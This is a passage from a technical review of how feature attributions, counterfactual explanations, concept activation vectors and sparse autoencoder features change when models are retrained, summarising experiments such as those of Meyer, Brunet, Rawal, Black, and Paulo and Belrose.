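| Retrained network | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

The top two features are income and credit score for the base network, and income and debts for the retrained one, so sign agreement is 50%. Income, credit score and debts all keep their signs, so the direction of contribution is consistent, but signed-set agreement fails because the top two features differ.

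The next table shows the results for the top five features on HELOC, with noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many slightly altered copies of an input, and Kernel SHAP estimates SHAP scores by sampling.

| Explanation | Sign agreement | Consistent direction | Signed-set agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 55% | 71% | 1% |
| LIME | 66% | 16% | 7% |
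| Kernel SHAP | 70% | 79% | 9% |
| SmoothGrad | 94% | 94% | 90% |

With plain gradients, retraining almost always changed the list of top five features, though their signs usually stayed the same. With LIME, at least one top-five feature changed sign in 84% of cases. This is worse for an applicant, who could be told first that a feature hurt her application and then that it helped.

Results on the other data sets were similar, except that LIME reached 84% signed-set agreement on Adult, partly because any two lists of five features chosen from six share at least four.

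SmoothGrad's 90% is less reassuring than it looks, because its sign agreement of 94% implies that in the remaining 10% of cases the two explanations shared only about two of their five signed features on average. Meyer and colleagues also didn't check how well SmoothGrad described each network. Averaging over a neighbourhood can hide a real difference between two networks at the applicant's position, although the average may be more useful to her if she is considering a large change.

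### Separating the model from the explanation method

A plain gradient involves no random sampling, so its instability must come from the networks. LIME and Kernel SHAP sample randomly and can produce different explanations for the same network, and the experiment doesn't separate that variation from the effect of retraining. Meyer and colleagues describe no control in which they explained the base network twice. They attribute LIME's lower stability mostly to the number of samples it used.

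Two of their tables suggest how large the sampling effect might be. Both appear to cover the top three features on the WHO data with the same kind of network. Plain gradients have a consistent direction in 83% of cases in both tables, while LIME's figure is 35% in one and 52% in the other. They computed LIME and SHAP explanations for only 100 randomly chosen test cases per comparison, which probably added to the gap between LIME's two figures.

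*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) ran the missing control for SHAP by repeatedly explaining the same prediction from a fixed model. With a sample of 100 background cases, the explanations differed substantially between runs, even when the model was very confident. A SHAP explanation that changes after retraining might therefore have changed without retraining.

*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with medical images. A network might recognise pneumonia equally well before and after fine-tuning, while Grad-CAM, a method that highlights influential regions, picks out different parts of the scan. The paper argues that one attribution method alone can't show whether the network's internal workings changed, and recommends comparing several methods. For LIME or SHAP, explaining the unchanged model twice is a more direct check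 because it reveals variation caused by random sampling. Grad-CAM doesn't use random sampling, so a second method is more useful there.

### Weight decay, smooth activations and fine-tuning

The next table shows how training choices affected plain gradients on the WHO data. Softplus is a version of ReLU with a rounded corner, and a smaller $\beta$ makes it rounder. Both softplus networks had weight decay of 0.001. The last column gives signed-set agreement for the top three features.

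| Network | Change in parameters | Change in gradient | Signed-set agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no weight decay | – | 0.295 | 19% |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.001 | 3.50 | 0.150 | 18% |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.01 | 1.79 | 0.003 | 30% |
| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | 2.60 | 0.102 | 29% |
| Softplus, $\beta = 5$ | 1.97 | 0.076 | 39% |

The strongest weight decay made explanations about 100 times as stable as no weight decay when measured by the distance between gradients, but it raised the share of the top-three feature lists preserved, which is what a person would read, only from 19% to 30%. Weight decay, like a ridge penalty, probably shrinks the scores themselves, which also shrinks the distance. Gradients changed 25 times as much with softplus ($\beta = 5$) as with the strongest weight decay, yet softplus preserved more of the top-three lists.

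Stronger weight decay barely affected accuracy on test cases. The smoothest softplus network was slightly less accurate than the ReLU network with the same weight decay (91.5% versus 93.9%), but after the shift the gap was only about one percentage point.

Meyer and colleagues also recommend fine-tuning instead of training from scratch. For ReLU networks with a weight decay of 0.001, the parameters changed by 1.53 after fine-tuning and 3.50 after retraining, but the gradients changed by nearly the same amount, 0.122 and 0.150. These results aren't directly comparable, because the base networks were trained on the WHO data for 4,000 epochs in the fine-tuning experiment and only 80 in the retraining experiment.

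Higher learning rates, smaller batches and longer training of the base network made explanations less stable on HELOC. In a smaller set of experiments with tree-based models, random forests had more stable explanations than single decision trees. For XGBoost, a gradient boosting program, stronger regularisation made SHAP more stable, but LIME's results were erratic and sometimes became more stable as noise in the training data increased. More noise is unlikely to make a model's behaviour more consistent, so this may be another sign of LIME's own sampling variation.

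### Equally accurate models with different explanations

A bank that retrains its network may also start from new random values. Meyer and colleagues excluded the effect of this change by reusing the old values. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) measured it with the data held fixed in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, using two credit data sets and one of car-insurance claims. For each data set, they trained 1,224 models (408 combinations of model type and settings, with three random seeds each) and kept the 36 that best separated good risks from bad. They also trained 100 models with the best combination, changing only the random seed.

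Brunet and colleagues used Shapley values, the scores that SHAP estimates, to explain the risk predicted for 1,000 people. Computing these values requires random samples, and they used the same samples for every model. Two models that always gave the same output would therefore get identical explanations, so any difference between the models' explanations reflects a difference between the models themselves.

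The table gives the chance that two of these models differ on a person's top five features. "Any difference" means the top fives contain different features or give a shared feature different signs. "Reversed sign" means at least one top-five feature raises the predicted risk under one model and lowers it under the other.

| | UCI Credit Card | Give Me Some Credit | Safe Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
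| Different seeds, any difference | 67% | 47% | 61% |
| Different seeds, reversed sign | 9% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Best 36 models, any difference | 90% | 70% | 89% |
| Best 36 models, reversed sign | 55% | 29% | 24% |

Brunet and colleagues (2022) call the reversed-sign measure "contradicting direction of contribution" (CDC). Meyer and colleagues (2023) adapted it as "consistent direction of contribution" and kept the abbreviation, so a high CDC is bad in the first paper and good in the second.

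The decisions themselves were much steadier. If the lender or insurer accepted half of all applicants, two equally good models disagreed on 4% to 13% of them, depending on the data set and the group of models. Disagreement about a person's risk did not reliably predict disagreement about the reasons. The two kinds of disagreement were essentially uncorrelated on two of the data sets, and weakly to moderately related on Give Me Some Credit. A bank therefore can't find the fragile explanations just by looking for applicants whose predicted risk varies between models.

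For linear models, Brunet and colleagues worked out when a sign can reverse. If a model's average squared error can exceed the minimum by up to $\varepsilon$, the weight of a feature independent of the others can lie anywhere in an interval of width

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n x_{k,n}^2 + \alpha}},$$

where $x_{k,n}$ is the value of feature $k$ for person $n$ and $\alpha$ is the ridge penalty. With standardised features, no penalty and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, any weight smaller than 0.1 can change sign. Correlation widens the interval. If income and credit score have a correlation of 0.99, their weights can change sign even if they are as large as 0.7.

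*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) studies models of gene activity that predict equally well but disagree about which genes are important. The range of settings that researchers search when choosing a model can change which genes they report, even when it doesn't affect accuracy.

Brunet and colleagues acknowledge that faithful explanations should differ when models differ. But they argue that an explanation is of little value to an applicant, and may even harm her, if she doesn't know how long the model behind it will remain in use.

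One possible remedy is to average models into ensembles, which are more alike than single models. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) measured the angle between the explanations of different models and found that the explanations of ensembles agreed more closely than those of single models. Like averaging surrogates, averaging models reduces only the differences due to chance.

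### Credit data with few defaults

Most borrowers repay, so a credit model has few examples of default to learn from. Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024), in *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, used British mortgage data from 2016 to 2020 and progressively increased the imbalance between defaulters and other borrowers. Both LIME and SHAP became less stable. Results were similar on two public credit data sets.

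In *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025) extended the experiment to more types of model. They set aside 300 loans from each of four public data sets, then drew training sets of constant size with default rates between 1% and 30%. For each rate they drew 25 training sets, trained a new model on each, set up LIME and SHAP again and explained the same 300 loans.

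They measured stability in two ways. The coefficient of variation for loan $i$ is

$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \frac{\sigma_{ip}}{\mu_{ip}},$$

where $\mu_{ip}$ and $\sigma_{ip}$ are the mean and standard deviation of feature $p$'s importance over the 25 models, and $P$ is the number of features. Sequential rank agreement, despite its name, measures disagreement: it averages the variance of each feature's rank over all features that reach the top ten at least once. The first measure gives every feature equal weight, so an importance that varies between 0.001 and 0.003 counts as much as one that varies between 0.1 and 0.3. The second ignores features that never reach the top ten.

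LIME and SHAP were both less stable, as measured by the coefficient of variation, when defaults were rarer, especially at rates of 1% and 3%. On the Give Me Some Credit data set, whose original default rate is 6.7%, stability also fell when the rate rose to 25% or more. The stability of the rankings varied less regularly with the default rate, and on two data sets SHAP's rankings didn't become steadily less stable as defaults became rarer.

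The experiment can't show whether the proportion of defaulters matters or just their number. Because the total size is fixed, a training set with 1% defaults contains one thirtieth as many defaulters as a set with 30%. For the smallest data set, with 1,000 loans, that leaves about seven defaulters, and choosing a different seven can easily produce a different model. At 30%, each training set is just large enough to include every available defaulter, so the 25 models share far more data. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which explanations of equally good models became more consistent as the training data grew. A large bank with a 1% default rate may therefore have much steadier explanations than these results suggest.

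Ballegeer and colleagues focused mainly on cost-sensitive models, which give more weight to expensive mistakes. In their set-up, approving a borrower who defaults costs 75% of the loan. Compared with assigning everyone the average default rate, ordinary XGBoost reduced the average expected cost by 29% and the cost-sensitive version reduced it by 55%, although the latter was somewhat worse at ranking borrowers by risk. Averaged over the types of model, the cost-sensitive versions had less stable LIME and SHAP importance scores than the ordinary versions at every default rate on all four data sets.

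They suggest that the cost of each loan obscures the relationship between a borrower's features and default. Another likely factor is that a few very large loans can dominate training, which has much the same effect as having fewer defaulters. Setting up LIME and SHAP again for every model also adds sampling variation, but this affects both kinds of model, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

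*A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring* (2025) applied the same two measures, and a third for individual predictions, to SHAP rankings under perturbed data. It concludes that predictive performance alone is not enough to judge whether a credit model is reliable.

### Evidence from models in use

Meyer, Brunet, Ballegeer and their colleagues all trained their own models on stored data. None of them recorded how the reasons a lender gave real customers changed after it updated a model in use. Tahvildari describes a pilot study of credit scoring and uses the term "explanatory drift" for explanations that shift over time although nothing appears wrong with the model. Tahvildari calls this problem largely unaddressed.

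Explanations could change more or less in practice than they do in laboratory experiments. A real lender may train on far more loans and change its model only slightly at each update, which would keep explanations steadier. It may also add features, change its definition of default or switch to another type of model, which could make them less stable. Brunet and colleagues found far more reversed signs between models with different settings than between models with different seeds. A lender could measure the change by keeping each retired model and explaining the old and new models' predictions for the same past applications, using the same random samples for both.

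## Tests of counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a single changed input, so it has no weights to compare. Instead of coefficient mismatch, an analyst can measure the distance between the old and new counterfactuals for the same person, or check validity, which is whether the old counterfactual still gets the desired output. These two measures can give different results from each other and from coefficient mismatch.

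### Distance and validity

Suppose a linear model approves an application when $x_1 + x_2$ is at least 3, where $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is credit score, both rescaled. It rejects an applicant at (1, 1), and the nearest point it would approve is (1.5, 1.5). The table shows three ways refitting might change the model.

| New weights | New threshold | Coefficient mismatch | New counterfactual | Distance from old one | Old counterfactual's score |
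|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.7) | 3 | 0.36 | (1.68, 1.40) | 0.21 | 2.85, rejected |
| (0.8, 1.3) | 3 | 0.36 | (1.31, 1.50) | 0.19 | 3.15, approved |
| (2, 2) | 6 | 1.41 | (1.5, 1.5) | 0 | 6, approved |

The first two changes have the same coefficient mismatch and move the counterfactual about equally far, but only the first harms an applicant who followed the old advice. Doubling the weights and threshold gives about four times the mismatch and changes nothing for her. Coefficient mismatch therefore doesn't predict harm to the user, and the distance the counterfactual moves predicts it only partly.

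This assumes that the linear model makes the decisions. If it is a surrogate for a network, refitting it changes only the advice, and the network still determines whether she gets the loan.

Validity is sensitive to tiny changes in the model because the nearest counterfactual lies exactly on the decision boundary. If the boundary is equally likely to move in either direction, about half of all nearest counterfactuals will become invalid, however small the move. A target of (1.6, 1.6) would have protected the applicant against the first change in the table, but it is 0.85 away instead of 0.71.

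### Small changes to the applicant

Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021) measured distance while the model stayed fixed. In *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, they define instability as the expected distance between the counterfactual for an input and the counterfactual for a noisy copy. For a linear classifier whose weight vector $w$ has length 1, and noise with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the expected squared distance is

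$$\operatorname{trace}(\Sigma) - w^\top \Sigma\, w.$$

Noise at right angles to the boundary doesn't affect the counterfactual, which lies on the boundary wherever the applicant starts. Noise along the boundary moves the counterfactual as far as it moves the applicant. With independent noise of variance 1 in each of $d$ features, the counterfactual moves by an expected squared distance of $d - 1$, which Artelt and colleagues call a "curse of dimensionality". But the same noise moves the applicant slightly more, by an expected squared distance of $d$, so this result is little evidence of instability.

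Their experiments fit this reading. For three kinds of classifier, adding noise of variance 1 to an input moved its nearest counterfactual by a median of 9 to 10 on wine data, 23 to 24 on breast cancer data and 54 to 58 on handwritten digits, measured as the sum of the changes in all features. The noise alone moves an input by about 0.8 per feature, or roughly 10, 24 and 51 for these data sets.

Artelt and colleagues recommend "plausible" counterfactuals, which must lie where real examples of the desired class are common. These moved less in every comparison, and by only about 2 on the wine data. This may be because the requirement sends many people to the same region. The comparison doesn't include how much further people must go to reach a plausible counterfactual.

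Nonlinear models can produce much larger jumps. Many programs search for a counterfactual by starting at the applicant and adjusting the candidate step by step, so two similar applicants can end up with different counterfactuals. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed that a dishonest model owner could exploit this. They built models whose counterfactuals appeared to require equally large changes from two groups of people in an audit, although a small change to the input gave one group counterfactuals that required changes up to 20 times smaller. Adding noise to the starting point of the search removed most of this effect, but that model's accuracy was 75%, compared with about 81% for an ordinary one. The researchers designed the models to mislead, so the experiment shows how large the jumps can be but doesn't measure how common they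 are.

The applicant may also fail to follow the advice exactly. *Generating robust counterfactual explanations* (Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off between tolerance for such errors and closeness to the original input. In the two-feature example, suppose she misses her target by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each feature. If she aims for (1.5, 1.5), which is on the boundary, she succeeds half the time. For a 95% chance of success, she must aim 0.16 beyond the boundary, which lengthens her path from 0.71 to 0.87.

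### Retraining on new data

Experiments on retraining usually report validity, since an applicant who has already acted on the advice needs to know whether it still works. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, trained a model on one data set, computed counterfactuals for everyone it rejected, trained a second model of the same type on newer or different data, and gave it the old counterfactuals. They used three pairs of data sets:

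- bail records from 1978 and 1980, with more than 8,000 cases each
- school records from Jordan and Kuwait, with 129 and 122 students
- German credit records before and after a correction of coding errors, with 900 applicants each

The table shows the percentage of counterfactuals that stayed valid when a gradient-based search for the nearest counterfactual had produced them.

| Model | Bail | Schools | German credit |
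|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.7 | 34.0 | 96.1 |
| Random forest | 99.3 | 23.5 | 63.2 |
| Gradient boosting | 99.5 | 42.9 | 76.3 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Small neural network | 8.6 | 50.0 | – |
| Large neural network | 99.9 | 69.7 | 100 |

Almost none of the counterfactuals for the old logistic regression on the bail data worked on the new one, even though both models were at least 94% accurate. The choice of search method could also reverse a result. A second method, which uses only feature values that occur in the data, had 97% validity for the support vector machine on the bail data and 0% on the credit data.

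Such extreme results are less surprising for linear models, whose nearest counterfactuals all lie on or just beyond one flat boundary. If retraining moves the whole boundary away from the rejected applicants, nearly all of the counterfactuals fail, and if it moves the other way, nearly all survive. Rawal and colleagues derive a formula for the first case. If the distances by which counterfactuals overshoot the boundary follow an exponential distribution with mean $1/\rho$, and the boundary moves away by $\delta_m$, the share that fail is

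$$1 - e^{-\rho\,\delta_m}.$$

When counterfactuals have an average overshoot of 0.1, a movement of 0.1 invalidates 63% of them. Quite a small change in the model can therefore reduce validity to 0%.

The design has no control in which the second model is trained on a fresh sample of the original population. The Jordanian sample had only 129 students, so a model trained on another sample from Jordan might also have invalidated many counterfactuals.

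Upadhyay and colleagues tested their worst-case method, ROAR, with a similar design. They used the same German credit correction, loans to small businesses in California over successive years, and students at two Portuguese schools. The table gives validity after retraining a logistic regression, with the average cost (the sum of the changes in all features) in brackets.

| Method | German credit | Business loans | Students |
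|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 54% (1.02) | 31% (3.57) | 29% (8.37) |
| Search limited to actionable changes | 53% (0.85) | 16% (1.50) | 43% (5.29) |
| ROAR | 94% (3.13) | 98% (3.14) | 67% (10.88) |

On the credit data, ROAR required changes roughly three times as large as those from the gradient search. On the business loans, its changes were smaller than the gradient search's, but more than three times as many of its counterfactuals stayed valid. The gradient search had evidently changed applicants' features a lot without moving them far past the decision boundary.

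When an old counterfactual fails, the lender can either honour it, possibly against the evidence of new data, or discard it and upset the person who relied on it (Leofante, 2023).

### Retraining on almost the same data

In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2021), Black, Fredrikson and colleagues trained a base network on each of six data sets, then trained 100 variants of it for each of two tests. For one test, they removed a single random record from the training data and kept the same starting weights. For the other, they kept all the data and changed only the random seed.

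The next table compares counterfactuals found by minimizing Euclidean distance with those produced by Stable Neighbor Search (SNS), the paper's method for improving an existing counterfactual. The two percentages are the shares of counterfactuals that remain valid after removing one record and after changing the seed, and the number in brackets is their average distance from the applicant.

| Data set | Smallest-distance search | With SNS |
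|---|---|---|
| German credit | 64%, 44% (4.49) | 100%, 94% (6.23) |
| Seizures | 36%, 23% (8.23) | 98%, 87% (9.60) |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 52%, 51% (0.06) | 100%, 100% (0.21) |
| Warfarin dosing | 65%, 70% (0.54) | 100%, 100% (0.90) |
| HELOC | 45%, 39% (0.11) | 100%, 100% (1.71) |
| Taiwanese credit | 73%, 28% (2.65) | 100%, 96% (4.68) |

Another search method did even worse on the seizure data, where only 6% of its counterfactuals remained valid after either change. An applicant could hardly accept that the advice she received no longer worked because the bank had deleted one other person's record.

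Black and colleagues found that a counterfactual's distance from the original input explained at most 17% of the variation in failure rates on one data set and about 6% or less on the other five. Rawal and colleagues had argued that more distant counterfactuals are less likely to fail. Black and colleagues also proved that, even in a network with one hidden layer, moving a person further from one decision boundary can bring them closer to another. The extra distance helps only if it leads to a region where the network is confident and its output changes slowly.

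SNS looks for such a place near the starting counterfactual $x$ by solving

$$\arg\max_{x' \in B(x,\delta)} \int_0^1 \sigma(t x')\,dt,$$

where $B(x,\delta)$ contains the points within distance $\delta$ of $x$, and $\sigma$ is the network's probability for the desired class. The integral averages this probability along a straight line from the zero vector to $x'$. The derivation replaces the steepest slope along the line with a lower bound on it, so a high value doesn't guarantee that the network is flat there. The evidence for SNS is the experiment itself, and the extra cost varied a great deal. The average distance rose by 17% on the seizure data but became about 15 times as large on HELOC.

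### Guarantees and their cost

Testing a counterfactual on 100 retrained networks does not guarantee that it will be valid for the next one. In *Formalising the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2022) instead require a counterfactual to stay valid for every network whose weights and biases differ from the current ones by at most $\delta$. They replace each weight with an interval and calculate the range of possible outputs, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for approval is above the highest possible score for rejection, the counterfactual results in approval under every network in the set.

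If each weight in the two-feature example can vary by up to 0.1 while the threshold stays at 3, the lowest possible score is $0.9(x_1 + x_2)$. The nearest guaranteed counterfactual then moves from (1.5, 1.5) to (1.67, 1.67), and its distance from the input rises from 0.71 to 0.94. Guarding against the change in weights to (1.2, 0.7) requires a $\delta$ of 0.3, which moves the counterfactual to (2.14, 2.14), more than twice the original distance from the input.

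Jiang and colleagues found significant deficiencies in every existing method they checked against this standard. The standard is strict, partly because the interval calculation can treat connected outputs as independent. A counterfactual that fails the check may still be valid for every network in the set. *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) develops the interval approach further.

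Limiting the change in weights has the same flaw as coefficient mismatch. To allow the harmless doubling of weights in the first example, $\delta$ would have to be 1. Each weight could then fall to zero, and no counterfactual would qualify.

*Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) avoids this by limiting how much the model's predictions can change while letting its parameters change by any amount. Its method gives each counterfactual a stability score and accepts only those that score above a chosen minimum. In one set of results, raising the minimum from 0.5 to 0.9 increased validity after retraining from 52% to 89%, but also increased the average distance from 0.65 to 0.91.

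Much of that gain may come from choosing counterfactuals further from the original input. The simplest measure in the same comparison, which doesn't sample points around the counterfactual, gave 61% validity at a distance of 0.68, compared with 62% for the full score. At a distance of 0.76, the simplest measure gave 71% and the full score 67%.

A bank can also estimate the chance of failure by retraining its own model repeatedly. If 29 independently retrained models all approve a counterfactual, the bank can be 95% confident that at least 90% of models retrained in the same way would approve it, because $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05. This bound doesn't cover other kinds of retraining, and it doesn't hold if the bank used the same 29 models to choose the counterfactual. Research on guarantees continues with *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model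 Change* (2024), which appeared at the KDD conference in 2025, and ElliCE, which Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova presented at NeurIPS the same year. ElliCE seeks provable robustness across a "Rashomon set", a collection of models that fit the data almost equally well.

Estimates of how much effort protection adds differ widely. In the logistic regression results above, following ROAR's advice took at most about four times as much effort as following that of ordinary methods. *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (2022), which lets the user choose an acceptable failure rate, reports that ROAR and a related method required up to 10 times as much effort as its own. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) reports distances up to 30 times as long for ROAR. Both papers compared ROAR with their own methods and tested it against errors in the inputs or in carrying out the advice, which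 it wasn't designed for. Even so, the 2024 paper found that for a neural network, the average ROAR path could be longer than the distance between the two most widely separated people in the data, and advice that requires so large a change is useless even if it stays valid.

### Counterfactuals as a check on the surrogate

An analyst can also use counterfactuals to test a surrogate before perturbing the data. The analyst finds one counterfactual with the surrogate and another with the black box for the same person, then compares them. DFKI's catalogue credits this idea to Amparore and colleagues (2021), who treat similar counterfactuals as a sign that the two models have similar decision boundaries.

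This check can catch errors that fidelity misses. The earlier surrogate used income where the black box used credit score, and both models approve at 0 or above. For an applicant at −1 on both features, the surrogate's counterfactual raises income by 1, while the black box's raises credit score by 1. The two counterfactuals are 1.41 apart, and the black box still rejects the applicant after the income increase.

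The ROAR experiments show this failure on a large scale. For neural networks, Upadhyay and colleagues fitted a LIME surrogate near each applicant or student and used it to search for actionable changes. Even on the original network, the resulting counterfactuals were valid for only 16% of applicants in the German credit data, 59% of applicants in the business loan data and 76% of students. A gradient search on the network itself reached 100% validity on all three datasets.

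ROAR also used LIME surrogates here, and its validity on the original networks was 78%, 98% and 100%. Its extra margin therefore compensated for surrogate errors as well as later retraining, and testing only the retrained network can't separate these two benefits.

Some researchers instead test a counterfactual on a second black-box model trained on the same data, but DFKI warns that the explanation isn't necessarily bad if the two models disagree.

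### Recourse and continuity

Recourse is the ability to change a decision by changing one's own features. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that an explanation method can't both always offer recourse and vary smoothly with the input.

Their result covers feature attributions, and also counterfactuals, because subtracting the original input from a counterfactual gives a list of changes, one per feature. Suppose a user at $x$ can move at most a distance $\delta$. An attribution $\varphi(x)$ is recourse sensitive if, wherever the user has a successful option, it points towards one:

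$$\varphi(x) = \alpha(y - x), \qquad \alpha > 0,$$

where $y$ is a reachable point with a good enough outcome. The theorem says that some continuous model exists for which no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and continuous. It makes three assumptions:

- The value of a change to the user depends only on the model's outputs before and after it.
- Some change in output would satisfy the user, but leaving the output as it is would not.
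- The possible inputs include a straight line longer than $\delta$, along which the user is free to move.

Fokkema and colleagues use the example of a website that accepts a profile picture if the squared difference in brightness between the person and the background is large enough. Let $x$ be the difference in brightness, and suppose the website requires $x^2 \geq 1$ and the user can change $x$ by up to 1.2.

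1. For a rejected picture with $x$ below −0.2, only a decrease works, so the attribution must be negative.
2. For a rejected picture with $x$ above 0.2, only an increase works, so it must be positive.
3. A continuous attribution must therefore equal zero somewhere between −0.2 and 0.2.
4. In that range both directions work, but an attribution of zero recommends neither, so the method fails to offer recourse.

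If the user could change $x$ by at most 0.9, no change would succeed for pictures near zero, and the attribution could pass through zero there without harm. The theorem still applies with that limit, but to a different model. In tests on a picture with almost no contrast, LIME, SHAP and two gradient-based methods all gave flat attributions that didn't help the user.

Counterfactuals always offer recourse if it exists, so they cannot always vary continuously with the input. Suppose a model with two features approves everyone outside a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. Applicants at (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) are almost identical, but their nearest counterfactuals are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), on opposite sides of the circle.

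The theorem doesn't establish how many people are near such a jump. Fokkema and colleagues expect the problem in most nontrivial models, since it arises whenever some people must move one way, others must move the opposite way, and those in between can move either way. They prove that it disappears if the set of approved inputs is convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two approved inputs is also approved. Each person then has a single nearest counterfactual, which varies continuously with the input. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but few complex models do.

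Another way around the theorem is to describe the model with new features in which it is linear. A method can also give the user several options at once, such as making the background either lighter or darker, because a set of options can change gradually even when the single best one jumps. If a method has to give up one of the two properties, Fokkema and colleagues would keep recourse.

The same jumps can mislead a test that retrains the model. Suppose retraining moves the centre of the circle from (0, 0) to (0.02, 0). The nearest counterfactual for the applicant at (0.01, 0) jumps from (1, 0) to (−0.98, 0), almost the full width of the circle. If the bank had originally advised her to go a little further, to (1.1, 0), that advice would still work.

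## Tests of concept vectors, sparse autoencoders and circuits

Researchers have also run refitting tests on explanations of a neural network's activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes an input. The researchers don't describe this work as testing surrogate models, and the explanations differ in how closely they resemble surrogates.

### Concept activation vectors

A concept activation vector (CAV) represents a human-chosen concept, such as stripes, as a direction in a layer's activations. An analyst collects images of stripes and a set of random images, records the layer's activations for each, and fits a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The CAV is the classifier's coefficient vector. The classifier is trained on the analyst's labels rather than the network's outputs, so it isn't a surrogate and has no fidelity to measure. Coefficient mismatch still applies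 directly because the classifier is linear.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how much a CAV changes when the analyst draws new random examples and keeps the concept examples. They add up the variances of all the coefficients, which gives half the expected squared mismatch between two independently fitted CAVs. For logistic regression with $N$ random examples and coefficients $\beta_N$, they prove under mild conditions that

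$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N - \beta_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma).$$

The variance therefore falls roughly as $1/N$ and the typical mismatch as $1/\sqrt{N}$. Increasing the number of random examples from 10 to 300 should cut the variance by a factor of 30 and the mismatch by a factor of about 5.5. Wenkmann and Garreau fitted 50 CAVs at each of several sample sizes in that range, for networks that process images, tables, text, and images with text. The variance fell at close to the predicted rate in all of them.

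The TCAV score, the number people usually read, is the share of a class's images, say zebras, for which a small step along the CAV raises the network's score for that class. In most settings, its variance stayed roughly constant as $N$ grew. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to images for which the step has almost no effect, so that a tiny change in the CAV reverses the effect's sign. If 20% of the zebra images are like this and all reverse together, the TCAV score changes by 0.2, however small the change in the CAV. If the effect on an image is small but not exactly zero, its sign would eventually settle as $N$ grew, so a plateau at 300 examples may not last. For a steadier score, they recommend averaging several runs with a modest $N$, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

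None of this covers changes to the concept examples. Wenkmann and Garreau cite work by Ramaswamy and colleagues, which found that CAVs for the same concept could have low cosine similarity when they came from different data sets. Using more random images can't fix that, because each CAV may have converged to a different limit.

### Matching the features of sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates a layer's activations $h$ by adding up a few items from a learned list of thousands:

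$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Researchers call the items features, although they are directions in the activations, not columns of input data such as income. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. In a TopK SAE, it keeps only the $k$ largest. An SAE reconstructs the activations of one layer, not the network's final output, so it is at most a surrogate for part of the network.

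Subtracting one SAE's weights from another's would be meaningless, because the order of the features is arbitrary. Shuffling an SAE's features leaves every reconstruction the same but would produce a huge coefficient mismatch. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, therefore match the features first:

1. They calculate the cosine similarity between every decoder vector in the first SAE and every decoder vector in the second.
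2. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, pairs each feature with exactly one partner so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. They repeat both steps with the encoder vectors.
4. A feature counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7.

The second step finds the pairing with the highest total similarity, which can differ from giving each feature its nearest neighbour in turn. Suppose feature A has similarities of 0.90 and 0.80 with X and Y, and feature B has similarities of 0.85 and 0.10. Pairing A with X first leaves B with Y, for a total of 1.00. The algorithm pairs A with Y and B with X, for a total of 1.65, and both pairs pass the threshold. In practice the choice hardly matters, since Paulo and Belrose got almost the same share of matches with nearest neighbours.

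A similarity of 0.7, or an angle of about 46 degrees, is far above chance in the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, the small language model used most in the experiments. The best of 32,768 random directions would typically reach only about 0.15.

### Random seeds and training data

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same eight billion tokens (short pieces of text) in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed, and the SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

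The data never changed, so these differences aren't sampling noise. SAE training can end at many different local optima depending on its starting weights, whereas least squares has a single best solution for a given data set. An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), had described its training as robust to the seed, but that seed determined both the data samples and the starting weights, so the test can't separate their effects.

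Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should treat consistency between runs as a goal and report it routinely. Their measure averages the similarity of the matched pairs instead of applying a threshold. For two SAEs with $n$ features each and decoder vectors $a_i$ and $a'_j$, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\max_{M} \sum_{(i,j)\in M} \frac{|\langle a_i, a'_j\rangle|}{\|a_i\|\,\|a'_j\|},$$

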